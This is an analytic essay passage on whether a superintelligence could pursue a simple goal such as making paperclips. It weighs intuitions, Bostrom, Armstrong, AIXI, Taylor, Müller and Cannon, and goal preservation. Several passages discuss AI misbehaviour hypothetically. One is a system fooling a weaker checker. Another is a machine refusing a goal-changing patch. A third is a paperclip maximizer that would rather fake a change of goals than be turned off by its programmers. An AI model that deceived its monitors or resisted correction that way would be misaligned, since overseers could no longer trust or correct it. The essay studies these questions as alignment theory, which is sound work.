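Huemer's principle allows for this. He distinguishes two kinds of reason for doubting an appearance. If a stick looks bent in water but feels straight, the feel is evidence that it isn't bent. If we learn that a red-looking object is under a red lamp, we have no evidence that it isn't red, but its looking red is no longer much evidence that it is, because it would look red under that lamp anyway. The lamp moves the likelihood ratio close to 1. An explanation of why people would find a paperclip maximizer absurd whether or not one could exist would likewise make that intuition weak evidence for the objection's conclusion, but it wouldn't show that the conclusion is false.

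### Where the intuition may come from

One likely source of the intuition is that all the minds we know well share one evolved design. Bostrom compares the philosopher Hannah Arendt with the comedian Benny Hill. Their personalities seem vastly different to us because we compare them only with other humans. But we might not be able to tell their brains apart if we saw them side by side, and a microscope would show the same types of neuron in the same layers. Bostrom thinks the two minds are close together within the range of all logically possible minds. A mind that wants only paperclips is far outside the range we are used to, and we would expect it to seem absurd to us for that reason alone.

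The ordinary meaning of "smart" can also mislead us. When we call someone smart, we often mean partly that they are wise, and a wise person wouldn't devote a life to paperclips. Someone who asks whether a superintelligence could do so may instead answer the easier question of whether a wise person would. Kahneman and Klein describe the same kind of substitution. When people are told that a student called Julie read fluently at age 4, they guess that her college grade average is about as impressive as her early reading. They are rating how precocious she was, which is too weakly connected to her college grades to justify the guess.

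People may also have a considered belief that great intelligence brings wisdom, and this belief could make the paperclip maximizer look absurd to them. The feeling would then add no support to the belief. Huemer discusses a similar example from the philosopher Susanna Siegel. Jill believes for no good reason that Jack is angry, and this belief makes his face look angry to her. Siegel doubts that the look of his face can support the belief. Huemer thinks it can, provided Jill has no idea that her belief is affecting what she sees. Even on his view, she would lose this support once she found out. An objector who suspects that the feeling comes from a prior belief about wisdom should defend that belief directly.

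We also tend to read our own feelings into other things. Bostrom mentions people who say that their car "really didn't want to start this morning". He borrows a better example from Yudkowsky. Covers of old science fiction magazines sometimes showed a bug-eyed alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist probably never asked whether a giant insect would find a human woman attractive. He found her attractive and treated this as a property of the woman that any observer would notice. Calling paperclips boring may be the same mistake, because boredom depends on the observer. A person's boredom at the thought of paperclips is evidence about human beings.

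None of these explanations comes from an experiment on how people react to paperclip maximizers. They are plausible because the same habits show up elsewhere, but some people may have the intuition for a better reason. By Huemer's test, an intuition about a strange scenario is especially likely to mislead us when we never meet the scenario in ordinary life, when it resembles one we do meet, and when the right judgments about the two differ. We never meet superintelligences, and the paperclip maximizer resembles a brilliant person with a ridiculous obsession. But defenders of simple goals and objectors disagree about whether the right judgment about the machine differs from the right judgment about the person, so neither side can assume its own answer.

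### Why so many people count as so few cases

More than eight billion people are alive, and as far as we know none of them cares about only one trivial thing. This is weaker evidence about unfamiliar minds than we might expect from such a large sample, because human minds are very similar and similar cases add less than independent ones. In the same way, someone who wanted to know the average price of bread in a country wouldn't learn much by asking a hundred customers of the same bakery.

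Statisticians have a formula for this. If there are n cases and each pair of them is correlated to degree r, their average is as informative as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent cases. When r is 0, the formula gives n, so every case counts in full. When r is 1, it gives 1, because every case is a copy of the first. Suppose, again only for illustration, that r is 0.5 for human motives. Then ten people count as 1.8 independent cases, a hundred people as 1.98, and eight billion people as almost exactly 2. As n grows, the result approaches 1 divided by r and never exceeds it, so adding another billion people would make practically no difference.

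Nobody has measured r for human motives, and its value matters a lot: humanity counts as about ten cases if r is 0.1, but only about one if r is 0.9. The value of r depends on how alike people are by the standard of all the minds that could exist. The comparison of Arendt with Hill suggests that they are very alike by that standard, even though a saint and a gangster want very different things. Other animals would add only a little to the sample, since they also evolved.

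Two independent cases still provide some evidence. Laplace's rule of succession, a traditional way to predict from a small sample, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After two minds that both had several goals, it gives a 75 percent chance that the next mind will too. After eight billion independent ones, it would give near certainty. The human record therefore supports the objection, but only modestly. Even the 75 percent assumes that the next mind comes from the same range as the others, which may not be true of a machine that engineers build in a different way from evolution.

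The same reasoning applies when nearly everyone in a room finds the paperclip maximizer absurd. Their agreement adds little evidence if their reactions come from the same evolved psychology and the same ordinary meaning of "smart". With the ratio of 1.06 from the earlier example, a hundred independent reactions would together provide evidence of more than 200 to 1 that such a mind is impossible. But if a hundred people with shared influences count as about two independent ones, the combined ratio is only about 1.11, which would take someone from 50 percent to about 53 percent.

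### The record of similar judgments

We can also assess an intuition by checking how similar ones have turned out. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a chess program able to beat anyone would have general intelligence and be as temperamental as a person. It might refuse a game because it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which had neither general intelligence nor a temperament, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

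Hofstadter's guess closely resembled the objection. In people, great skill at chess comes with moods and a range of interests, and he expected the same of machines. He chose boredom as the sign of a real mind, as Lumpenspace did decades later. But his mistake was about what it takes to play chess. Deep Blue was not generally intelligent, so its success doesn't show whether a generally intelligent machine would get bored.

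More recent cases come from Pinker's comments on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In his open letter to Pinker, Alexander says that at each stage Pinker seemed to find it implausible that AI would become more intelligent than it already was. He dates the first such prediction to 2019, around the release of OpenAI's GPT-2. By 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had noticed that GPT-2 and GPT-3 failed at very easy arithmetic, such as adding one trophy to two already on a table. Alexander argued that larger models would overcome such failures, and by his account Pinker guessed they wouldn't, but GPT-4 could do the sum. In 2023 Pinker pointed out that current models couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and wrote, "I doubt it will improve exponentially".

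Alexander is Pinker's opponent, and he chose these examples to embarrass him. Doubting that progress will be exponential is also a much weaker claim than predicting it will stop. But other accounts support the general picture. Aaronson (2022), in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, recalls that in their email exchanges Pinker, Marcus, Hofstadter and Ernest Davis were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports, in *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, that Pinker has since admitted he underestimated how capable language models would become.

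Pinker was wrong about what language models could do, but he could still be right about what machines would want, which is the subject of the objection. Lumpenspace and Israetel both expect AI far beyond human ability, so Pinker's record on that subject has no bearing on their version of the objection. IT之家 reports that Pinker also hadn't expected AI companies to release products so recklessly. That mistake was about people, and it is a reason to be wary of his forecast that no technologically sophisticated society would put a paperclip maximizer in charge. Confident people on the other side have also been wrong. Simon, whose account of intuition Kahneman and Klein adopted, predicted with Allen Newell in 1958 that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, but it took almost forty.

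These examples show that experts on the mind can be badly mistaken about which abilities and traits a machine must have together. That is a reason to put the likelihood ratio for such intuitions closer to 1 than to the chess master's 9. We can't use the examples to estimate how often such judgments fail, because there are only a few and writers remember them because the judgments were wrong.

### The intuition on the other side

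People who believe that a superintelligence could have a simple goal also rely on intuition. Bostrom writes that "one can easily conceive" of an AI whose only fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to maximize the number of paperclips. Like the objection, his claim rests on what a person can imagine. If experience with human minds is a poor reason to rule out such an AI, it is also a poor reason to think one is possible.

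Being able to imagine something doesn't prove that it could exist. For about two thousand years, people tried to find a way to divide any angle into three equal parts with only a compass and an unmarked ruler. They could easily imagine succeeding, and some thought they had, but in 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that no such method exists. They couldn't have discovered this by examining what they imagined.

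Intuitions about a superintelligence with a simple goal may be unreliable because we imagine too little. Philosophers who distrust this kind of intuition sometimes use the example of transparent iron. Anyone can picture a clear sheet of metal and call it iron, but this doesn't show whether iron atoms could let light through. Similarly, someone who pictures a superintelligent paperclip maximizer probably pictures a robot, a factory and a heap of paperclips, but not how the machine represents the world, how it learns, or what keeps its goal in place while it learns. If great intelligence did conflict with a simple goal, the conflict would probably be in those details. Huemer says that difficulty in vividly imagining a scenario should lower our confidence in intuitions about it, and no one can imagine a superintelligence in any detail.

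Pinker makes a broader version of this charge in remarks that the economics blog Marginal Revolution quotes in *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023). He complains that discussions of the threat from AI have lost touch with evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology, real AI and every other source of knowledge outside "the theater of the imagination", and that people start with a couple of assumptions and add one dubious step after another. This is a fair complaint about anyone who treats the paperclip story as evidence. It also applies to Pinker when he calls the story preposterous, unless he can point to findings in those fields that rule it out.

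The earlier figures give Bostrom's intuition some support, but that support depends on the difference between two small guesses. If 95 percent of people would find the machine absurd if it were impossible, and 90 percent if it were possible, then 5 percent and 10 percent would not find it absurd. Someone who can easily conceive of it is therefore twice as likely to turn up if it is possible, a better ratio than the objector's 1.06. Changing the 95 percent to 92 percent lowers the ratio from 2 to 1.25. People who spend years thinking about such machines may also come to find them easy to conceive through familiarity alone, whether or not the machines are possible.

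Intuition therefore gives the objector only a small reason to doubt that such a mind is possible, and Bostrom only a small reason to think it is. The human record is a somewhat better reason for doubt. It gives some support to the guess that the next mind will also have several goals, but it leaves open whether a mind with only one could exist. Defenders of the possibility claim can give up "one can easily conceive" if they have arguments that don't rest on imagining such a mind, such as Yudkowsky's about the alien who pays for paperclips, but an objector who has only the feeling of absurdity can't give up intuition so easily.

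## The case that a highly capable system can have a simple goal

The best argument for the possibility claim, that some possible mind combines superintelligence with a simple goal, is a description of how to build such a mind. A reader can check a design step by step without imagining what the finished machine would be like, so the argument doesn't depend on our intuitions about unfamiliar minds, which are unreliable.

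### A planner with a replaceable goal

One kind of planner has three parts. Its search comes up with plans. Its world model predicts the possible outcomes of each plan and how probable they are. Its scoring rule gives each outcome a number. To evaluate a plan, the planner multiplies the score of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results, which gives the plan's expected score. It then carries out the plan with the highest expected score.

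Suppose the search finds two plans. Plan A has a 0.9 chance of producing 100 paperclips and 40 stamps. Plan B has a 0.5 chance of producing 300 paperclips and 10 stamps. A plan that fails produces nothing.

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected paperclips | 0.9 × 100 = 90 | 0.5 × 300 = 150 |
| Expected stamps | 0.9 × 40 = 36 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 |

The machine chooses plan B if the scoring rule counts paperclips and plan A if it counts stamps. A programmer can therefore reverse the choice by changing only the scoring rule. Both versions of the machine consider the same two plans and make the same predictions, so their knowledge is the same.

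The argument that a programmer can give a brilliant machine any goal does not imply that a programmer can also make it believe that 2 + 2 = 5. Arbital discusses this comparison. The planner can count paperclips instead of stamps without its predictions getting worse, but a false sum would go into its world model and spoil them. For example, a machine that expected two pairs of crates to make five crates would keep running short of steel.

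Nothing in the design limits how good the world model and the search can be. If engineers ever build versions that far exceed human ability, they could attach a rule that counts paperclips, and the result would be a superintelligence with a simple goal. Whether it would keep that rule if it could rewrite itself is a separate question. This strongly supports the possibility claim, but it assumes that superhuman prediction and search can be separate from the goal, and that the world model contains something for the rule to count. I supplied the number of paperclips in my two plans, but a real machine would have to find that number in its own world model.

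### The ideal limit

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter took this kind of design to its limit in AIXI, an idealized agent that tries to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number the agent receives along with its other sensory data. AIXI considers every program that could be producing what it observes and gives shorter programs more weight, halving the weight for each extra bit of length. It then works out which actions would earn the most reward on average across all these programs. Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, notes that no other agent is better at maximizing reward, up to a finite constant, and that AIXI will work with any reward signal.

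No computer can run AIXI, because that would require determining which of infinitely many programs never produce an answer, and no general method can do this. Some variants, such as AIXI-tl, limit the length and running time of the programs. A computer could run these in principle, but they would need far more computing power than is practical.

AIXI is also a worse example of a paperclip maximizer than it first seems because, like AIXI-tl, it can maximize only what it receives through its senses. Armstrong overlooked this in an earlier draft, *General purpose intelligence*, but a commenter corrected him, and the published paper refers to reward signals instead. AIXI therefore supports the idea that an extremely capable system can have a simple goal, but that goal is high reward rather than paperclips.

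We can infer less from it about machines that could exist in our universe. Armstrong tries to extend the argument to such machines by imagining an agent with AIXI's resources whose task is to design the real-world machine that best serves some goal. The machine it designs could exist even though the agent itself could not. This shows only that each goal has a best possible machine, and for some goals that machine might not be very intelligent.

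AIXI also does little to support the claim that a simple or odd goal adds no difficulty of its own, because an inefficiency that would cripple a real machine makes no difference to one with unlimited computing power. Paul Christiano raises this problem in the comments under the Arbital article. He thinks the only robust argument for the thesis is that agents with unlimited resources can probably have any goal, and he points out that we can't infer from this how efficient a real agent would be. Yudkowsky answers in the article that nobody has given a reason why paperclip maximizers should be harder to scale down than machines that maximize worthwhile happiness.

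### Working for pay

Yudkowsky's argument about the alien who pays for paperclips avoids this problem because it starts with agents with limited abilities. An expert the alien hired would have to find out which plans produce the most paperclips. That is a factual question, and its answer doesn't depend on why anyone is asking.

This argument bears on the no-extra-cost claim. The Arbital article points out that a critic who says a paperclip maximizer would fall behind for lack of curiosity is claiming to know a better way to make paperclips than the machine does. But a machine that understands the value of research as well as the critic does will do the research even without curiosity.

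Armstrong has a harsher version, in which someone holds a gun to your head and orders you to do some pointless task. You would work hard at it, and the threat wouldn't make you any less intelligent. He suggests combining the gunman and the victim in one machine. A checker, which wouldn't need to be clever, would count the paperclips and erase the rest of the machine if there were too few. The rest would be a capable system whose overriding goal was to survive.

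But a system much cleverer than its checker would have a reason to fool it, and would make paperclips only as long as making them was easier than cheating. The hired expert is similarly tempted, since she wants the money and would take it without making any paperclips if she could. An agent that wanted the paperclips themselves would gain nothing by faking them, which is one reason to think it would be at least as good at making them as the expert.

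The expert is weaker evidence about how such an agent could come to exist. A chemist the alien hires may have learned chemistry out of curiosity, ambition and fear of failing her exams. Her knowledge would be useful to an agent that wanted only paperclips, but an agent with only that goal from the start might not have acquired it as easily. This hardly affects the possibility claim, because engineers could perhaps copy the knowledge from one machine to another. It is a more serious problem for the no-extra-cost claim, especially if engineers have to train a machine's knowledge and goals together.

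### What a critic of the thesis has to accept

Armstrong also defends the orthogonality thesis by considering what would follow if it were false. There would have to be some goal that no efficient real-world machine could have. A society with a million years, vast resources and every reason to build a machine with that goal would fail. No pattern of rewards could train such a machine, and no environment could cause one to evolve. Even a rich and determined society couldn't achieve the goal by its own efforts, because Armstrong counts the society itself as a kind of machine. He calls these "extraordinarily strong claims". The last one is absurd if the goal is to make paperclips, since factories already make them by the billion.

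The list is less damaging to a critic than its length suggests, because Armstrong himself says that the later claims all follow from the first. A critic with a good reason to accept the first could therefore accept the rest. In the example of the society, people can make enormous numbers of paperclips while also caring about other things, such as their children. The example therefore shows that the planning is possible, but not that a mind with no other final goal could do it.

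His argument about oracles is better. He defines an oracle as a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world, including what would happen if someone took a particular action. Suppose engineers connected an oracle to a machine of ordinary human ability whose goal was to make paperclips. The machine could ask about one action after another and choose the one that would lead to the most paperclips. Together they would be a superintelligence with that goal. Anyone who says that no such superintelligence is possible must therefore say either that nobody could build the oracle or that connecting it to the machine would fail.

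This has the same design as the planner, with the oracle as the world model and the human-level machine supplying the search and the scoring rule. The search is the weak point, because a human-level machine would only ask about actions it could think of. If the oracle also suggested plans, the pair would be much more powerful, but the oracle would then have to be very good at finding plans for a goal it doesn't share, as hired experts routinely are. Still, the argument assumes that a superintelligent oracle is possible, and someone who thinks great intelligence always brings goals of its own could reject that assumption.

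A more basic objection is that Armstrong mostly refutes a view that few careful critics need to hold. This view, which he calls convergence, is that every superintelligence people design would end up with one of a small set of goals, whatever its designers intended. A critic could agree that this is far too strong and still expect most superintelligences to have similar goals.

Armstrong's wording sometimes blurs the difference between what is possible and what is likely. He first claims that highly intelligent agents with almost any goal "can exist", and later defends the claim that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on an agent's goals. A reader could easily take the second claim as a forecast. But he also writes that specific teams will build the first AIs using specific methods, and that for them the thesis is mainly a warning that intelligence alone won't guarantee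 good goals. In the earlier draft he went further, predicting that by the time people were about to build such machines, they would know enough to expect particular goals, either those the designers wanted or those that resulted from specific mistakes.

His argument therefore supports the possibility claim but doesn't affect the likelihood claim. It only slightly supports the no-extra-cost claim, because he doesn't say how efficient an "efficient" machine has to be, and a paperclip maximizer that wasted half its computing power might qualify.

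### Two systems with reversed aims

Programmers have also reversed the aims of real systems. In antichess, players must capture a piece whenever they can, and they try to lose all their own pieces. Programmers adapted Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any human player, to this game. They changed which moves were legal and how the engine valued its pieces, but kept its basic method of searching ahead. Someone who knew only ordinary chess would think the adapted engine was giving away its queen for no reason, although it plays antichess very well.

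Researchers at OpenAI reversed a system's aim by accident. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), by Ziegler, Stiennon, Wu and colleagues, describes training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in a positive and happy way. People picked the happiest continuation from each set of four, and a second model learned to predict their choices. The researchers trained GPT-2 using those predictions as a reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model's writing. When this worked as intended, people preferred the new model's continuations to the original's 88 percent of the time, according to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019).

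Then a change to the code introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward, so training favored the continuations that people would like least. The researchers say this would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, so the model kept writing natural English. They had told the people rating the text to treat sexually explicit content as strongly negative, and the model quickly learned to write only that, however innocent the opening passage. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

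Unlike the thought experiments, these systems were real, but they were narrow. An antichess engine has no information about the world beyond the board. GPT-2 wrote roughly one sentence at a time, and the reversed reward shaped its training. Nobody showed that the model had a goal of its own or made plans to achieve it.

An objector could also use the GPT-2 experiments to argue that pursuing a single goal makes a mind incoherent. Ziegler and colleagues print samples from a model they trained to score well on a similar measure of happiness, this time with the correct sign but without the penalty. One includes the words "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". When GPT-2 was trained on the score alone, it stopped writing sensible sentences, so its fluency depended on the penalty.

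A defender can answer that this particular score didn't require sensible sentences, whereas a goal that requires a broad range of abilities gives a machine a reason to keep them. A machine that cared only about paperclips might lose any ability that didn't help it make them, such as writing good poetry. But it would have a reason to stay good at metallurgy, engineering and predicting what people will do, because mistakes in these would mean fewer paperclips.

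These cases modestly support the possibility claim, because they show that people can reverse what a capable system aims at without ruining the abilities it needs. They offer less support for the no-extra-cost claim, because nobody measured whether the reversed systems were any harder to build or run. The sign error produced a result nobody wanted, but one accident isn't enough to support the likelihood claim, because we can't infer from it how often such accidents happen or whether engineers would notice one before deploying a much more powerful system.

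### Whether a real machine divides so neatly

The planner example has only two plans, so the machine can score both. A real planner would face far more plans than it could examine, so it would have to use the scoring rule to decide where to look. It would also have to decide what to learn. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips has more reason to study steel than glue, and the reverse may be true for one whose goal is to make stamps. Over time, the two machines would develop different searches and world models, even if they began with the same ones.

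*Orthogonality is expensive*, a summary of an argument by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, describes a related drawback of being able to pursue any goal. A system that often faces the same kind of problem can save effort by storing what worked before, as a chess player does when she memorizes openings. But the stored answers suit a particular goal, and her openings would be useless in antichess. A system that could switch to any goal at any time would have to do without such shortcuts, and Millidge thinks this would make it too inefficient to be the normal case.

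If he is right, engineers may not be able to replace a finished superintelligence's goal without changing anything else. But that is a difficulty with switching goals. A machine that had always made paperclips could store shortcuts for making them, just as a machine with a nobler goal could store shortcuts for pursuing it. The claim that simple goals involve no extra difficulty would be in doubt only if their shortcuts were worse.

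Christiano's doubts address the claim more directly. In his comments on Arbital, he imagines a powerful agent with many internal processes, some of which are good mainly at spreading themselves. The agent might have to work constantly to stop them from taking over. An agent that only wanted to survive and expand could let its internal character drift and avoid that work. He also suggests that some useful methods may work only toward goals about the machine's own sensory data, and that redirecting them toward objects in the world might always use up part of its resources. In either case, a paperclip maximizer would have to use resources that some other agents could save.

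Even a small loss of productivity caused by a system's goal could matter. In Christiano's toy model, two projects compete and the more productive one takes over the world. Their productivity varies randomly, typically by a factor of about two. If one project's goal makes it 5 percent less productive, its chance of winning falls from 50 percent to about 48 percent. He calls a loss of this size regrettable but far from catastrophic. A much larger loss would make paperclip maximizers rare wherever there was serious competition, even if they were possible.

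But these burdens aren't particular to simple goals. Christiano says that if some goals are incompatible with high intelligence, human values are much more likely to be among them than making paperclips. One reason is that a complicated goal takes more storage and more communication inside the machine, because every part needs enough information about the goal to serve it. People who find the paperclip maximizer absurd usually expect the machine to have a richer and better goal, but by this argument the richer goal would take more storage and communication.

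### What counts as a paperclip

In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Jessica Taylor attacks the division between intelligence and goals more directly. She argues that an agent can't be divided into beliefs that improve with intelligence and values that stay fixed. Becoming more intelligent tends to change an agent's values, she says, but doesn't lead all agents to the same ones. She calls the relation "oblique" because values are neither independent of intelligence, which Bostrom calls "orthogonal", nor fully determined by it.

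She argues that behavior doesn't reveal where beliefs end and values begin. Suppose a machine must build a factory in the north or the south, and thinks there is a 50% chance of a flood. The northern factory would make 100 paperclips if there is a flood and none otherwise. The southern one would make 150 if there is no flood and none if there is. The expected numbers are 50 and 75, so the machine builds in the south.

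A second machine thinks a flood is twice as likely as no flood, but counts a paperclip made during a flood as only half a paperclip. Its expected scores are 2/3 × 50, or about 33, and 1/3 × 150, or 50, so it also builds in the south. It would make the same choice as the first machine in any other decision that depended on the flood. Taylor infers that if intelligence affects beliefs, as it surely does, it probably affects values too.

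This inference is weaker than the arithmetic. An engineer could tell the machines apart by reading their code, though not from the choices alone. The machines would also respond differently to new evidence. If flood records showed that floods were rare, the second machine would revise its belief about floods but would have no similar reason to change how it counted paperclips.

Taylor prefers an argument about limited computing power. Calculating expected scores exactly is far too hard in a complicated world, so agents of modest intelligence tend to have preferences that don't fit any single scoring rule. More intelligent agents are under pressure to become consistent, because others can exploit inconsistent preferences. If someone prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples, a trader could keep swapping the fruits with them in a cycle, charging a small fee each time. If Taylor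 is right, intelligence and goals aren't independent. But wanting as many paperclips as possible is a consistent preference, so this argument doesn't rule out a superintelligence that has it.

Her argument about concepts is a greater problem for paperclips. A scoring rule has to refer to something in the machine's picture of the world, and that picture will change as the machine learns. A skeptical commenter on the Arbital article gives the example of a machine whose goal is to produce as much phlogiston as possible, the substance early chemists thought burning things gave off. Once the machine learns enough chemistry, it will find that phlogiston doesn't exist, and its goal won't determine what it does next. The commenter asks why paperclips should be different. Paperclips do exist, but a machine might discover that static electricity can hold papers together and have to decide whether a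 charged scrap of plastic counts as a paperclip.

Engineers could try to make the machine translate its goal whenever it adopted a new picture of the world, by working out which arrangements of particles matched its old idea of a paperclip and scoring those. Taylor finds the existing proposals for this unsatisfying, though she says a good solution would change her mind. She expects paperclips to be a natural category for minds at about the human level and an increasingly awkward one for minds far above it. If so, a superintelligence would have to do extra work to keep making paperclips, which is a real objection to the claim that this goal adds no difficulty. It is a weaker objection to the claim that such a superintelligence is possible, because an awkward translation could still work.

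Any goal that refers to ordinary things has the same problem. "Person", "health" and "happiness" are at least as hard to translate into particles as "paperclip", so the argument gives no reason to expect a superintelligence to drop paperclips in favor of human welfare. Taylor doesn't think superintelligences would have to be good. Some simple goals are also much less vulnerable to this problem than paperclips. The molecular squiggle in the Alignment Forum's version is defined in terms of atoms, and that definition should survive more scientific revolutions than the definition of a paperclip. A machine that calculated the decimals of pi would still have to decide what counts as calculating a digit, but nothing it learned about physics would change the digits.

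## Whether a mind that examines its goals would give up a simple one

Israetel is probably right that a superintelligence could change its desire for paperclips, since a machine that can improve its own software can presumably edit the part that scores outcomes. But it would need a motive. Some philosophers think general intelligence would provide one, because it includes the ability to question one's own aims. Others think a superintelligence would discover moral truths and act on them.

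### Two meanings of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, examine the usual argument that superintelligent AI threatens humanity. Its premises are that superintelligence is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that the orthogonality thesis is true. Müller and Cannon accept both, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. To get out of our control, a machine would need general intelligence, the kind people have, which lets us step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing. The orthogonality thesis seems true to them only of instrumental intelligence, which serves a goal without questioning it. If they are right, the argument's conclusion does not follow, because its premises are about different kinds of intelligence.

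Müller and Cannon's main example is a hugely improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. People who worry about AI expect such a machine to realize that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that it could win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can think so far beyond the board would never go on to realize that stabbing the opponent would hurt her, or that some things matter more than winning at Go.

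The simplest answer is that a machine could realize that stabbing hurts and not care. One participant in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, describes a situation in which a decent person would behave like a machine that cares only about Go. You are certain that everyone else is in a secret prison and that the people around you are unconscious characters in a simulation. If white wins a certain game of Go, everyone goes free, and if black wins, they will all suffer forever. You would bribe the character playing black and break promises to it, while still understanding what a promise is. Because you care about suffering, you would need to believe that the characters feel nothing before you could act this way. The machine could do the same things while knowing that its victims were conscious.

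Müller and Cannon also give examples of people who step back from a task. An adult playing chess with a small child may let the child win. A general may give up a battle, whereas a foot soldier carries out his orders. But the adult wants the child to have fun, and the general wants to win the war. Each changes an instrumental goal to serve an aim they already had, as a paperclip maximizer would if it closed one factory to build a better one. A general who decided that the war wasn't worth winning would be a better example of someone reconsidering the aim itself.

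### Judging a goal by a goal

Müller and Cannon list four claims a defender of the orthogonality thesis might make about a superintelligence: it couldn't reflect on its goals, it could but wouldn't, it would reflect on them but never revise them, or it would revise them but not act on the new ones. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, rules out the first because a machine that couldn't think about its goals would lack an ability that humans have, and so wouldn't be a superintelligence. He rules out the last because he uses "goal" to mean whatever an AI acts to achieve. He expects a superintelligence to reflect on its final goal at least sometimes, though how often may depend on its design. The remaining question is whether reflection would lead it to change that goal.

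A LessWrong commenter tries to settle this question by citing AIXI-tl, a theoretical design that maximizes reward and would never abandon that goal. Another participant answers that AIXI-tl doesn't reason about its goals at all, so we can't infer from it what would happen to a mind that does. This is a good answer, but it creates a problem for Müller and Cannon. If a machine could outperform us at everything practical without ever reflecting on its goals, it could be dangerous without having what they call general intelligence.

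Häggström argues that nobody can judge whether one goal is better than another without some standard, and that a machine deciding whether to change its goal uses the goal it already has as that standard. Suppose a paperclip maximizer will run for ten more days and makes 100 paperclips a day. Someone offers it a software patch that will take effect overnight and make it want thumbtacks instead. It can make 200 thumbtacks a day.

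1. The machine predicts what will happen if it refuses. It will make 1,000 paperclips.
2. It predicts what will happen if it accepts. It will make 100 paperclips today and 1,800 thumbtacks over the next nine days.
3. It scores both futures. Its scoring rule still counts only paperclips, because it hasn't taken the pill, so refusing scores 1,000 and accepting scores 100.
4. It refuses.

A machine that wants to make paperclips knows that if it agreed to want thumbtacks instead, it would make them successfully and have no wish to change back, but that wouldn't produce any more paperclips. People reason the same way about things they care deeply about. Gandhi would have refused a pill that made him enjoy murder, even if someone had assured him that he would be very happy afterwards.

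This tendency, goal preservation, doesn't depend on a wish to survive. Bostrom considers it in a sense more basic than survival, because software can copy itself. A paperclip maximizer could let someone delete it without objecting if a better paperclip maximizer would replace it.

Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler dispute part of this in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025). They argue that an agent that abandons its goal isn't failing to take the means to its ends, because it no longer has the goal by the time the goal goes unachieved. A critic discussing the paper on LessWrong illustrates this view with Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the desire overnight unless she presses a button. She doesn't press it. She paints on the first day and no longer wants a blue wall on the second, so on their view she is never irrational.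 The critic replies that she is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall blue and is giving up something she needs to get it.

The critic seems to be right about Marian if what she wants on the first day is a finished blue wall. But an agent might care about the future in some other way. Another participant in the discussion distinguishes agents by how they add up the value of future states. Write s for the state of the world on day t. An agent can maximize the sum of V₀(s), where V₀ is the goal it has today, or the sum of Vₜ(s), where Vₜ is whatever goal it will have on that day. It could also look no further than today. These agents respond differently to the pill:

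| How the agent scores the future | Refuse | Accept | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the goal it has today | 1,000 | 100 | Refuses |
| By the goal it will have each day | 1,000 | 1,900 | Accepts |
| Today's results only | 100 | 100 | Has no preference |

Only the agent in the first row is strictly a paperclip maximizer. It would preserve its goal, but another agent could be good at making paperclips without bothering to preserve that goal. This limits the argument for goal preservation, but it gives little support to the idea that a superintelligence would move on to something better. As the participant notes, the agent that scores each day by that day's goal would want to switch at once to a very easy goal, which might be for sand to exist.

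The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a supremely intelligent machine couldn't rise above its narrow view and see that preserving ecosystems is a better goal. Häggström answered that a machine that did this was never a paperclip maximizer, because its real goal was to make paperclips until it found something worthier. He later admitted that this answer has "a bit of circularity to it", because it assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable final goal of making paperclips, which is part of what he and Lindenfors disagree about. The pill example has the same limit. It shows what a paperclip maximizer would do, but someone who thinks that intelligence itself brings a standard for judging goals will deny that a superintelligence could be a paperclip maximizer.

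### When changing the goal pays

A paperclip maximizer would sometimes change its goal in order to get more paperclips. Miller and colleagues explain how with a game in which a machine makes a promise to a woman called Alice. To put numbers on it, suppose Alice owns a mine whose ore would make 100 paperclips, and the machine promises to pay her afterwards with steel that would make 10. Once it had the ore, the machine would end up with 90 paperclips if it paid and 100 if it didn't, so it wouldn't pay. Alice can predict this, so she keeps her ore and the machine gets nothing.

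Now the machine rewrites its goal so that breaking a promise counts as losing 50 paperclips, and lets Alice inspect the code. Cheating her would now score 50 and paying her would score 90. She sees this and hands over the ore. The machine ends up with 90 paperclips, which is better than none by its original goal. Everitt, Lea and Hutter mention the same exception in their *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), where an agent makes itself want to honor contracts so that others will deal with it.

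Miller and colleagues think that most cases of this kind will meet three conditions: the machine expects that changing its goal would better serve the old one, it cares how others will treat it, and they can see at least part of its goal. A machine with no serious rivals would not need anyone's trust.

The change can favor people. In the story that opens the paper, a paperclip maximizer realizes that its programmers may turn it off, so it gives their wishes as much weight as paperclips. Later it gives equal weight to paperclips, the programmers' wishes and the flourishing of humanity. When it becomes powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, it no longer wants to. But it changed because the programmers had power over it and could check its code. It would have preferred to fool them, since pretending to change would have let it make more paperclips.

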